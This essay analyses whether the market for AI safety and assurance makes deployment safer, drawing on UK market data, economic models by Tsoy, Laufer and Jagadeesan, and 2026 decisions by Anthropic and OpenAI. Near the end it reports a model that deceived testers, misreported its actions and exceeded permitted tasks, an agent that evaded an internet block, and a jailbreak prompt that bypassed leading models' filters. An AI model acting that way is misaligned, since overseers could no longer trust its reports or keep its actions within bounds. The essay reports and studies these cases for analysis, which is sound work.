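# Selling AI alignment and safety assurance: does the market make AI deployment safer?

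## What is sold as AI safety, and who buys it

The AI safety market consists of tools, tests, audits, certificates and insurance sold as ways to make AI systems safer or to show that they are already safe. The buyers are companies that build AI models, called developers, and companies that use those models in a product or service, called deployers. If a bank puts a chatbot on its website, the bank is the deployer and the company that built the chatbot's language model is the developer.

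Most of what is sold as AI safety is either alignment or assurance. Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its developers and users intend, within acceptable limits. Assurance is evidence about a system's safety that one party produces for another to rely on. The British government promotes assurance both as an industry in its own right and because it expects companies to adopt AI more readily once they have evidence that it works. Neither reason establishes whether the market gives anyone an incentive to deploy safer systems or only to hold the right documents.

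### Products that change a system and products that describe it

Some products alter how an AI system behaves. Safety training adjusts the model, typically by rewarding the answers its developer wants and penalising the rest. Guardrails are filters around a finished model that block or rewrite certain requests and replies. Monitoring software tracks a system in use and can raise an alarm or shut the system off. Interpretability tools let engineers examine the computation inside a model to trace a fault to its cause. Developers, who can alter the model, usually buy the training and interpretability tools, while deployers are the more natural customers for guardrails and monitoring.

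The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, published examples of good and poor AI practice in October 2026. *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (The Paypers, 2026) describes a modest example from one firm, which keeps a live list of signs that a customer may be vulnerable. The firm's chatbot uses the list to pick out people who may need a human adviser. A bank without the staff to build such a control could buy one from a software vendor, which would change how it treats some customers.

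Other products provide evidence about a system without changing it. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Red-teaming is an evaluation in which testers try to make the system misbehave. An audit checks a company's systems or practices against stated criteria and produces a report. A certificate is a statement by an outside body that a company or product meets a named standard, which may cover the company's management procedures rather than the AI itself. The outside bodies that do this work are called assessors. An assessor who works inside a developer, with access to unreleased models and internal records, is called an embedded evaluator.

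BSI, the British standards body, sells a service called AI Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), BSI examines a client's algorithms, models and data to verify independently that the system performs as intended, and measures bias by a published international standard. A chatbot vendor might buy this service to reassure a bank, or the bank might buy it to reassure its board.

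The boundary between products that produce evidence and products that change a system's behaviour is not always clear. Monitoring software produces evidence when it only keeps a log, but it can also change behaviour if it is connected to an off switch. A red-team exercise may find forty ways to extract another customer's data from a chatbot, and all forty still work until an engineer blocks them.

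### What the buyer of a chatbot cannot see

Suppose a retail bank buys a customer-service chatbot from a vendor, which rents the underlying language model from a developer. Before it signs, the bank can watch a demonstration and run a trial, but neither is likely to reveal rare failures. If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 conversations, a trial of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of finding none, yet a bank that handles a million conversations a year should expect about 100. ICAEW, the accountants' institute, notes in *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025) that a generative model can give different outputs for similar inputs, so repeating a question during the trial does not rule out a dangerous answer later.

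The vendor and the developer know more about the model than the buyer does, including what data went into it, which tests they ran and which ones it failed. Economists call this an information asymmetry. Outside assessors face it too. The UK government's roadmap lists several reasons why a company may not share the information an assessor needs, including commercial confidentiality, pressure to ship, and unawareness of the risks its own system poses.

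With most products, users notice faults, such as a leaking kettle. A fault in a bank's chatbot may go unnoticed, because a customer who gets a wrong answer about a missed mortgage payment may act on it and never learn that it was wrong. Economists call a product whose quality stays hidden even after purchase a credence good; medical treatment and car repair are the standard examples. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA found some firms had assumed their AI's output was clear without testing whether different groups of customers understood it.

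The chatbot also changes after the sale. In February 2026, members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026), a forum in which the Bank of England and the FCA meet industry, discussed how little firms can see of a model's design, performance changes and update schedule. Vendors often alter their systems at short notice, so the results of a test run in March may no longer apply to the chatbot in May.

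Much of the AI that organisations use comes from outside suppliers. In a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026, third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that financial firms reported and 53% of those the firms rated as highly material, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses and describe those firms, not the whole sector. Buyers increasingly negotiate contract terms on audit rights, information about training data and model behaviour, notice of updates, and who pays when something goes wrong. According to *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, by the technology trade association techUK, most operators in energy, water and transport also buy their AI, so buying is one of the few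 points at which they can insist on evidence.

Hidden quality can drive better sellers out of a market. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful vendor spends £100,000 to build and test its chatbot and a careless one spends £60,000. The bank would pay £120,000 for a safe chatbot and £70,000 for an unsafe one, but it cannot tell which is which. If it thinks the odds are even, it will offer no more than the average, £95,000. The careful vendor would lose money at that price, so it leaves the market or stops testing. Once the bank realises this, it lowers its offer to £70,000, and the careless vendor still makes a profit. This is adverse selection, in which worse sellers stay in a market because buyers cannot tell them from better ones.

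The obvious remedy is a certificate that careless vendors find harder to get than careful ones do. If any vendor can get one for the same fee and a few weeks of paperwork, the vendors with the most to hide have the strongest reason to buy it, and the certificate itself suffers from adverse selection.

### Harm outside the sale

Even a bank with full information about the product might buy too little safety. The contract is between the vendor and the bank, but a wrong answer hurts a customer, and perhaps the customer's family or a stranger whose personal data the chatbot discloses. Such harm is an externality, meaning a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price.

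Suppose, again with invented figures, that another round of testing costs £30,000 and would prevent £50,000 of harm on average, £20,000 of which the bank would otherwise bear in compensation and lost custom. Society would gain £20,000 from the test, but the bank would lose £10,000 by paying for it, so it declines. Regulation can make the bank bear more of the £50,000, as the FCA does by holding firms responsible for what happens to their customers even when an AI tool delivers the service. That responsibility doesn't cover people who take financial advice directly from general-purpose language models. They have no recourse if it goes wrong, and only 40% of consumers realise this, according to the FCA, as reported by The Paypers.

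The price of assurance can also leave out benefits to other firms. In the British survey, the three largest suppliers of models accounted for 54% of the reported relationships with model providers, so many firms depend on the same few systems. If a bank pays for a thorough test of one of these models, its competitors could use what it learns, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. Frontier Economics, the consultancy that measured the British market, lists four barriers to growth in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*: positive externalities such as this one, information asymmetries, uncertainty about the AI market, and companies' failure to coordinate.

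### From forum proposals to an industry

The idea of selling alignment developed on online forums where AI safety researchers discuss their work. In 2022 and 2023, contributors proposed "alignment as a service", in which a specialist firm would charge clients to make their AI systems behave as intended. Others proposed businesses that would audit models. Start-ups such as Aligned AI set out to make money from alignment itself.

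An early roadmap by the UK government cited accounting and cybersecurity as precedents, since in both an assurance market had grown alongside professional services. It noted that British cybersecurity employed 43,000 full-time workers and contributed nearly £4bn to the economy in 2019. The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, wanted the state to do more, and its *Assuring growth* (2024) proposed £10m of seed funding for priority technologies, £50m in prizes and milestone payments, and a three-year path to mandatory assurance standards.

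The measures that followed were smaller and voluntary. The government announced an £11m innovation fund in September 2025 and, as part of it, a £10.5m Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory in January 2026, according to ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means*. In June 2026 the government launched a consortium with BCS, the chartered institute for IT, to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for people who assess AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*.

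In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, techUK describes auditing as the most mature part of this industry but concedes that the profession needed to deliver assurance credibly does not exist yet. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, found that a range of factors hold back both supply and demand in the defence and security market. In Britain at least, officials now measure and subsidise the trade in assurance evidence, but alignment as a service has no comparable place in their plans.

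### How large the market is

The best official measure of the UK market comes from *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Frontier Economics, which DSIT commissioned to estimate the market, found 524 firms that supply AI assurance in the UK, with about 12,572 employees. Only 84 of the firms specialise in it. Another 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms, and 33 are "in-house adopters", apparently companies that do the work for themselves. DSIT left out charities, universities and research institutes because they do not sell commercial services.

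The headline number makes the industry look somewhat larger than it is. Specialists and AI developers employ 96% of the workforce, which leaves roughly 500 people across the remaining 215 firms. Developers are the largest group of suppliers and also major customers, so much of the activity involves the companies whose systems need checking. DSIT divides what is sold into two groups, advice and training, and technical tools for assessing systems. A company that sells only guardrails does not clearly belong in either group, so the count is a poor guide to the trade in products that change how AI systems behave.

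The 524 firms generate about £1.01bn in gross value added (GVA), of which the specialists contribute £0.36bn. GVA is the value of a firm's output minus the goods and services it bought to produce it. ICAEW and others have mistakenly called the £1.01bn revenue. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* puts the GVA of the whole British AI sector at £11.8bn, about half its revenue of £23.9bn.

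If the market keeps growing as it did over the previous five years, DSIT expects it to reach £6.53bn by 2035, or about 18% growth a year. Ten months later, the government's roadmap raised the projection to more than £18.8bn, or about 30% a year, if Britain removes the barriers to widespread AI adoption. The roadmap still used the 2024 figures of 524 firms and £1.01bn, and techUK was still citing £1bn in June 2026.

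Commercial forecasts are far higher. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports projections of up to $276bn for the global market by 2030, which would exceed the $184bn that DSIT quotes as an estimate of the entire global AI industry in 2024. Forecasts can differ this much because they use different boundaries (whether to count in-house work, say, or software that verifies how someone uses a chip) and different units, since revenue, GVA and potential spending are not interchangeable. They also rely on a second forecast, because demand for assurance depends on how widely companies adopt AI. DSIT's own estimate of the gap between current turnover and possible demand ranges from £1.08bn to £5.05bn. Some of the confusion comes from copying errors. Cavanaugh and Camilleri give the government's 2035 projection as a figure for 2030, and Computer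 Weekly applies it to the whole AI market.

The market's size is also a poor guide to quality. DSIT cites research by the World Privacy Forum, which found that more than 38% of the AI governance tools it examined mentioned, recommended or used faulty metrics that could cause harm. The British roadmap describes the quality of what assurance firms sell as "currently unclear". The bank that could not judge its chatbot may also be unable to judge the firm that audits it.

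### What the buyers want, and a test of what they get

Demand is strongest where safety checks were already routine. Specialist firms' main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, and DSIT concluded that most users of assurance seek it to protect their reputation. In its survey of 1,347 business leaders, 94% knew of compliance audits and 35% knew of red-teaming. The 35 members of the public in DSIT's focus groups judged technology by familiar brands, word of mouth and quality marks. A company that buys assurance to protect its reputation therefore has good reason to prefer a quality mark that customers recognise over a demanding test that they have never heard of.

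Governments tend to count adoption as success, but adoption is a poor proxy for safety. If a favourable report persuades fifty more banks to install the same flawed chatbot, the market grows but the chatbot also does more harm.

By a stricter test, a service improves safety only if it changes what companies build, release or use. Suppose the bank's assessor finds that the chatbot misstates the rules on overdrafts. The service passes the test if the vendor then retrains the chatbot, or if the bank postpones the launch or limits the chatbot to questions about branch opening hours. It also passes if the vendor had already fixed the fault because it knew an assessor was coming, even though the report would then find nothing wrong. The service fails if the bank files the report and launches the chatbot on the planned date with the fault still in it, because customers face the same risk as they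 would have without the assessment.

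## When profit leads companies to pay for safer models

A company that uses AI has a financial reason to make it safer when the AI's failures cost the company money. Suppose a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency may lose business once the story spreads, and a regulator may fine it. To avoid these costs, the agency can train the chatbot further on its own records or pay the developer of the underlying language model for extra safety training. How safe the chatbot becomes depends on how much of the harm costs the agency money, and on how the agency and the developer split the cost of making it safer.

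The travel agency example comes from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), an economic analysis of a market in which one developer rents a language model to several competing deployers. Tsoy calculates how much safety training the pursuit of profit would produce, then compares it with the amounts that would be best for the industry and for the market as a whole. The results are derived mathematically from assumptions about how companies behave, not from data on real companies.

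### How the companies decide

Tsoy's companies act in a fixed order:

1. The developer decides how much safety work to do on its model.
2. The developer negotiates an access fee with each deployer separately.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety work to add for its own use.
4. The deployers compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

Safety work here means collecting or generating training examples and using them to teach the model to avoid outputs such as toxic replies or unqualified advice. It therefore includes products that change a system's behaviour, but not audits or certificates.

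Every company maximises its own profit and anticipates what the others will do later. In the basic version, accidents cost the developer nothing directly. Its only reason to invest in safety is that a safer model saves the deployers money, and it can claim part of that saving when they negotiate the fee. By then, the developer has already paid for its safety work and cannot recover the money by refusing a deal.

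Tsoy writes a deployer's cost for each unit it sells as

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

The total cost, c, includes ordinary running costs and the cost of safety accidents. Of this total, a is the part that no amount of safety training can remove, and b is the part that training can reduce, measured for a model with only its initial safety. The deployer's own safety work, k, is counted in training examples, and the developer's, n, is measured on a scale where 1 means no extra work.

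The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the developer's general examples carry over to the deployer's business. If ρ is 0.5, 16 of the developer's examples are worth 4 of the deployer's own, and 64 are worth 8. The exponent β sets how quickly accidents become rarer as examples accumulate. If β is 1, doubling the effective number of examples halves the avoidable accident cost.

The returns shrink as the work goes on. With β at 1, going from 1 effective example to 2 removes half of b, while going from 10 to 20 removes only a twentieth of it. A deployer stops when another example would cost more than it saves, which happens at a target of

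k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here λ is what the deployer pays for each example, and A is how much profit it loses for each unit increase in its costs. The deployer then looks at what the developer has already supplied and adds whatever is missing:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

If the target is 12 and the developer's work is worth 4, the deployer adds 8. If the developer's work is already worth 12 or more, the deployer adds nothing.

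The target depends heavily on b, which includes only accidents that cost the deployer something. If three-quarters of the avoidable accident cost never reached the deployer because customers did not notice the failures, b would fall to a quarter of its value and, with β at 1, the target would halve. A test that exposed hidden failures to customers or regulators would raise b again. In this way, assurance could lead a company to buy more safety, even though the test itself does not change the model.

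### Four travel agencies and one developer

Suppose, purely for illustration, that four agencies (m = 4) rent the same model. Their services are moderately similar, with γ = 0.5 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Let β be 1 and ρ be 0.5. An example costs an agency four times what it costs the developer (λ = 4λ_p, where λ_p is the developer's cost). The developer has half the bargaining power (φ = 0.5), so it and each agency split their joint gain equally. The agencies pay by subscription.

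Under Tsoy's formulas, each agency's safety target is about 41% above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit, because the agencies compete. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which lets it sell more, partly by taking business from its rivals. With these numbers, the other three agencies together lose half as much profit as the agency gains from a cut in its costs. The agency has no reason to count that loss when it decides how much safety to buy.

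Travellers also gain from lower costs, because prices fall. Tsoy's measure of "market welfare" is the benefit customers get from their purchases plus the industry's profit. By this measure, the agencies' target is about 6% too low. Stronger competition could push the target above the level that maximizes market welfare too, but with services this similar, that would take more than seven agencies.

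The developer, by contrast, does too little. Suppose the agencies' target is 12 and each example costs the developer £1,000 and an agency £4,000. The table shows what happens at three levels of developer effort. Fees are measured against those the developer could charge if it did no extra work.

| Developer's safety work (n) | Cost to developer | Examples each agency adds | Cost to all four agencies | Total cost | Extra fees for developer |
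|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £0 | 11 | £176,000 | £176,000 | £0 |
| 16 | £15,000 | 8 | £128,000 | £143,000 | £24,000 |
| 64 | £63,000 | 4 | £64,000 | £127,000 | £56,000 |

The industry's total cost is lowest at n = 64, but the developer chooses n = 16. Going from 16 to 64 would cost the developer another £48,000 and save the agencies £64,000. The developer would collect only half of that saving, £32,000, in higher fees, leaving it £16,000 worse off.

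The chatbots are equally safe in all three rows, because the agencies always make up the difference. The developer's shortfall therefore makes safety more expensive without making the chatbots less safe, and the agencies bear the extra cost. (The figure of 64 holds only if the agencies' target is above 8, which is what 64 of the developer's examples are worth to them. With a lower target, part of that work would go beyond what the agencies would have done for themselves.)

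The agencies could fix this by jointly paying the developer a bonus of between £16,000 and £32,000 for the extra work, which would leave everyone better off. But each agency negotiates alone, and an agency that paid for the work would also improve its rivals' chatbots. Frontier Economics found the same failure to coordinate holding back the British assurance market. Tsoy suggests that a government could subsidise the developer's safety work and recover some of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

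The developer's choice also depends on how the agencies pay. If they paid per use rather than by subscription, the developer would choose about 12 instead of 16. A per-use charge raises an agency's costs and so reduces its sales, which makes it harder for the developer to turn the agencies' savings into income.

More competitors can make AI less safe. If ten agencies shared the same market instead of four, each would earn less and have less to gain from safety work, so their target safety level would fall from 12 to about 9. The developer, with ten customers to charge, would exceed that target on its own, and the agencies would add nothing. The chatbots would end up at about 9.4, compared with 12 when there were four agencies.

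### What these results leave out

Tsoy's analysis covers errors that become steadily rarer with more training data and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. An agency can estimate what bad advice about refunds will cost it over a year, but it has no comparable reason to pay for protection against a disaster whose cost would fall mostly on strangers and far exceed anything the agency could pay.

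"Market welfare" also leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers. A target 6% below the market-welfare level may therefore be much further from what would be best for travellers. In an appendix, Tsoy adds customers' uncompensated harm and finds that it can raise or lower the best level of safety. Usually it justifies more safety work. But safer chatbots are cheaper to run, so agencies sell more, and if training can remove only a small part of the harm, the extra use may do more damage than the training prevents.

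Another assumption is that AI doesn't disrupt the industry. The language model gives each agency only a modest cost advantage, and poor safety carries only a modest penalty, so no agency can use AI to drive the others out. This fits established businesses that add chatbots to their websites better than a market in which an AI-based newcomer could replace all the existing businesses.

In analyzing regulation, Tsoy assumes that the regulator enforces every rule perfectly, with proper audits and sufficiently large fines. Tsoy also assumes that deployers know how much safety work the developer has done before they negotiate its fee, which real buyers often do not. If the developer could do 16 units of work and claim 64, its fee would no longer depend on what it had done, and it would have little reason to do even the 16. In practice, the incentive Tsoy describes therefore needs someone to verify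 the developer's claims.

### How a weak safety rule can backfire

The agencies in the example always make up for what the developer leaves undone. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) analyse a market where the deployer does not fully do this, and find that a minimum safety standard can make the product less safe.

Their basic model has one developer and one deployer, who agree how to share revenue before either does any safety work. Revenue rises in proportion to the safety of the finished product. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. In the simplest case, the product reaches a safety level of 0.50 without regulation. If a regulator requires the deployer, but not the developer, to reach at least 0.49, safety falls to 0.49.

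Without the rule, the deployer adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever the developer has done. If the developer does less, the product is less safe and both companies earn less. With the rule, the deployer has to bring the product's safety level to 0.49 however little the developer has done, so the developer can stop its own safety work and leave the deployer to pay for all of it.

If the two companies always split revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 without the rule and makes a profit of 0.1875. With the rule, the developer contributes nothing and its profit rises to 0.245, while the deployer contributes everything and makes almost no profit. In the example that Laufer and colleagues use for their proof, the companies instead bargain over the split after they learn of the rule. The developer gets about 88% of the revenue, and safety still falls to 0.49.

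A drop in safety from 0.50 to 0.49 would hardly matter, but a weaker rule lowers safety further. With an equal split, a minimum of 0.38 lowers safety to 0.38, almost a quarter below the unregulated level. A minimum below 0.375 is too weak to change what the developer does.

Tsoy finds no such effect, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' use of quadratic costs and their lack of an explicit treatment of competition and bargaining. Two differences between the analyses seem to matter most, and either would probably be enough to prevent the backfiring. In Tsoy's market, each training example costs the same however many a deployer buys, so deployers keep buying until they reach their target. A legal minimum below that target changes nothing, because they would have exceeded it anyway. Tsoy's companies also negotiate after the developer has done its work. A developer that leaves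 more work to the deployers has less to sell and gets a lower fee, whereas a revenue share agreed in advance stays the same.

Tsoy's case is closer to a bank renting a finished model, while the market that Laufer and colleagues describe is closer to a developer and a hospital group agreeing to share revenue before they train a medical model.

Rules that apply to both companies can work much better. In the same simple case, requiring the developer to reach 0.5 and the deployer to reach 1 doubles the product's safety and raises each company's profit from 0.1875 to 0.25. The companies could not have achieved this with a promise, because the deployer acts last and by then would earn more by doing less than it had agreed. Laufer and colleagues describe regulation as a commitment device and point out that both companies would be willing to pay for one. A contract backed by an independent check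 might serve the same purpose. If so, profit-seeking companies would want to buy evidence from an assessor that the other party has done its share.

Tsoy's results also show that a safety rule can help companies without making anyone safer. A rule that made the developer in the travel example do 64 units of safety work would save the industry £16,000, but the agencies would cut back on their own safety work and the chatbots would be no safer. The chatbots would improve only if the rule required more than 144 units, but a rule that strict would reduce profits, and the developer might leave the market.

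### When a less careful company can compete

Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes a model less useful. If making a model safer worsens its performance, a careful company may lose customers to a less careful one. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, study this possibility in a market with one established developer and one newcomer.

The established developer has to meet a stricter standard. Because it has many users, a failure is more likely to be discovered, and some laws place heavier duties on models trained with more computing power. Jagadeesan and colleagues represent this as a limit on how unsafe each company's model can be before the company's reputation suffers, with a looser limit for the newcomer. Each company trains on a mixture of examples, some labelled with the answer best for performance and the rest with the safest answer.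 The established developer has to use more safe answers, which lowers its model's performance. The newcomer can enter the market once its model performs at least as well.

The newcomer may need far less data than the established developer. Even with unlimited data, the established developer's safety limit would hold down its performance, so the newcomer could catch up with a finite amount. When the established developer has a small dataset, the newcomer needs roughly as much data. Over a middle range of dataset sizes, a 16-fold increase in the established developer's data raises the newcomer's requirement only about eightfold, using a figure estimated from real language models. Beyond that range, the newcomer's requirement stops growing.

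The newcomer's advantage here comes from its looser safety limit, though greater competition may be welcome in itself. If scandals hurt only large companies, some customers will move to smaller ones whose models are less safe. The advantage shrinks as the two companies' limits move closer together and as the safest answer is more often the most useful one. Jagadeesan and colleagues use a simplified statistical model, linear regression, so their result shows how safety pressure could help a less careful competitor, but not how often it does.

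### What customers are willing to pay for

The three analyses make different assumptions about how customers respond to safety. Tsoy assumes that accidents cost deployers money, partly through damage to their reputation. Laufer and colleagues assume that revenue rises in step with safety. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that the better-performing model wins customers, provided it stays within its safety limit. None measures how much more a customer would pay for a safer model.

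The British government found concern for reputation among buyers of assurance, but that concern may not lead them to pay for safer models. A bank that wants to avoid embarrassment might pay more for a model that fails less often, or it might buy a well-known certificate and keep the cheaper model.

A direct test of whether customers pay for safety would compare what they pay for two models that perform equally well but fail at different rates. This is difficult because a new model usually differs from the old one in ability, speed and price as well as safety. Customers who leave a developer after an incident may also have had other reasons. Better evidence would come from a tender in which vendors quoted for the same chatbot at two guaranteed failure rates. The difference between the quotes would be the price of the extra safety, and the buyer's choice would show whether it was willing to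 pay it.

Some customers may even pay for less safe behaviour. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports experiments on whether training language models to win over audiences makes them misaligned. Its examples are a company that wants more persuasive sales pitches, a candidate who wants more votes, and an influencer who wants more engagement. Deception can help with all three, and the public bears most of the harm. A company that buys a sales chatbot may be pleased with the same behaviour that misleads its customers. If so, a market that gives deployers what they want would make AI less safe for everyone else.

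### Two decisions in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop developing more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. OpenAI seemed to move in the opposite direction that September, when it decided not to release a model that had done badly in safety tests.

The promise was part of Anthropic's framework for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old framework defined levels of AI capability, set the safety and security measures each level required, and included a commitment to pause. The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that approach on 24 February. It calls for safety roadmaps, risk reports and external review, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Version 3.4, issued in July, kept the appendix.

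Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

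*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic who had pushed for the change, points out that the company could always revise the policy containing the old promise. Earlier versions warned that Anthropic might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The author still accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the promise was binding.

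The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that many now expected it to make some effort on safety but nothing that would seriously interfere with its business.

OpenAI had planned an October release for GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to carry out complex tasks in ChatGPT and Codex with less human help. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

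The new model was less likely to become "lazy" when a task got difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, but OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. This is an example of the conflict between safety and performance that Jagadeesan and colleagues describe and Tsoy assumes does not exist. A competitor with a lower standard could have released a similar model and advertised its persistence.

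OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny when it made the decision. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and that another had accessed Australia's health system database. On 20 September, according to Mint, an agent in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training run.

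Profit could explain OpenAI's decision. A business that uses an AI agent will lose money if the agent exceeds its authority and then misreports what it did. Such businesses notice these faults and would pay less for a model that has them, much as Tsoy predicts. OpenAI could also keep selling the earlier GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up only the extra revenue the new version would have brought. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for slower development that month, which may have made a delay seem less costly.

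But concern for safety, or fear of what regulators might do after another incident, would also explain it. These motives all favoured the same choice, so the decision does not show which mattered most. Jain's explanation is evidence of what OpenAI tested and how it justified the result, but an outsider cannot tell from it what the company would have done if the delay had been more expensive.

Anthropic's motive is also uncertain, even though it openly cited competition. It could have dropped its promise to pause to protect its sales, or because it sincerely believed that less careful developers would take the lead if it paused alone. Withdrawing the promise also doesn't necessarily mean spending less on safety. In April, Anthropic reported that it had launched ambitious safety research projects and completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its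 safeguards.

The two decisions may not contradict each other. OpenAI held back a model whose known faults would have harmed its customers, who can refuse to pay. Anthropic's promise was about catastrophic risks, which would mostly harm people who aren't its customers. Profit gives a developer a much stronger reason to deal with faults that its customers notice than with risks to other people. Two decisions by two companies are too few to confirm this pattern, particularly as the explanations of their motives come from the companies themselves. Stronger evidence would be a developer that held back a profitable model because it endangered outsiders, even though its customers were satisfied and a rival was about to release something similar.

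## First-mover advantage, patents and secrets

A company that invents a better way to align AI systems can recover what it spent only if customers pay for the method instead of copying it. First-mover advantage, the extra profit from being first to sell something, lasts until competitors catch up. A patent or a secret can hold them off for longer, but it also keeps the method from companies that cannot afford it, which leaves their customers without the protection.

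### What a seller can own

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years from the date of filing, in exchange for publishing how it works. The owner can charge for licences or be the only seller. Most alignment methods are likely to stay useful for far less than 20 years, because developers replace their models every few months and a method built for one model may not suit the next. Patent offices often take years to examine an application and normally publish it after 18 months, so competitors can read the details before the inventor has a patent to enforce.

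Patents on training methods are also hard to enforce, because an outsider who can only query a rival's finished model may be unable to tell whether it was trained with the patented method. American and European law restricts patents on abstract ideas and mathematical methods, and much alignment research falls into these categories.

A seller can instead keep its method secret and offer it as a service. A bank's chatbot might send each reply to the seller's servers, which allow or block it, and the bank never sees the code. Secrecy costs little and doesn't expire, but an engineer who leaves for a competitor can take the method along. Outside researchers cannot look for flaws in a secret method or build on it.

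Secrets are also hard to sell. A buyer wants to know how a method works before paying for it, but once the buyer knows, it may no longer need to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962. A patent eases the problem, because the inventor can explain the method and still sue anyone who uses it without a licence.

Records of attacks and failures can stay useful longer than any one method, since the same trick often works on many models. *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Denis Shilov of White Circle, a Paris start-up, thought of a prompt in late 2024 that would get past the safety filters of every leading model. Such a prompt loses its value once developers block it, so a seller needs a steady supply of new ones, which it gets from attacks on its customers. A seller that sees an attack on one client can protect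 the rest the same afternoon, while a bank that isn't a client finds out only when it is attacked.

Buyers who cannot assess a product often rely on its maker's reputation, so a trusted company can keep earning money long after its original method is obsolete. A new company can benefit from its backers' reputations. White Circle's backers include leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Mistral and Hugging Face, according to Nolan, and a cautious buyer may find that list more persuasive than a technical paper. But a good reputation does little to spread safer practice unless the company's product works.

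Finally, a seller can gain an advantage by writing a standard that others have to meet. Recent examples are AIUC-1, whose author also arranges insurance for AI agents, and AEF-1, which a group of evaluators wrote for their own trade. The author can sell training and assessments, and has a head start on everyone who must comply. This advantage can last as long as buyers, insurers or laws refer to the standard. Publishing the standard spreads its requirements quickly, but the author has an incentive to write requirements that suit its own product.

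### Tests that only the seller can see

Assessors have a better reason than most sellers to keep secrets. Suppose a safety test has 1,000 questions and a model fails 100 of them. A developer that knows the questions can train the model on those 100 and get a perfect score, although the model still fails about one in ten similar questions that aren't on the test. If the questions are secret, the developer has to fix the underlying fault to improve the model's score.

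But only the assessor can check a secret test. If 80 of the 100 failures came from mistakes in the answer key, the developer couldn't prove it. The World Privacy Forum found faulty metrics in governance tools, which suggests that such mistakes are a real risk. An assessor that wanted to please a client could also swap in easier questions, and nobody could tell from the published score.

An assessor can reduce the problem without revealing its current questions. It can let a second assessor inspect the whole test in confidence, and publish old questions when it retires them. Before using the test, it can also publish a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the test's text, which would later show whether anyone had changed a question.

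An assessor's secret test questions can lose their value once they are used. If the model being tested runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every question. Unless the contract stops the developer from keeping the questions, the assessor has to write new ones for the next round. Writing them is expensive, but new questions also give customers a reason to come back.

### Aligned AI

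Aligned AI, an Oxford start-up, tried to sell alignment as a standalone product. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, founded it with Rebecca Gorman, who became its chief executive. The company was incorporated in December 2021, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for ALIGNED AI LIMITED*, and launched in February 2022, according to EA Forum's *Aligned AI*.

Armstrong (2022), in *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*, argued that alignment depends on "value extrapolation", getting an AI to apply what it has learned about human wishes to situations outside its training. Aligned AI would first offer "alignment as a service" for AI systems of limited ability. It hoped to spread its methods widely before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of what people can.

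The following month, Armstrong took questions from forum readers in *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, which includes an example of the problem. If people show an AI videos of happy people to explain what they want, it might interpret its goal as making people happy or as making more videos of happy people. The videos fit the second interpretation better. Aligned AI wanted a system that would identify and pursue both interpretations, instead of only the one that best matched its training.

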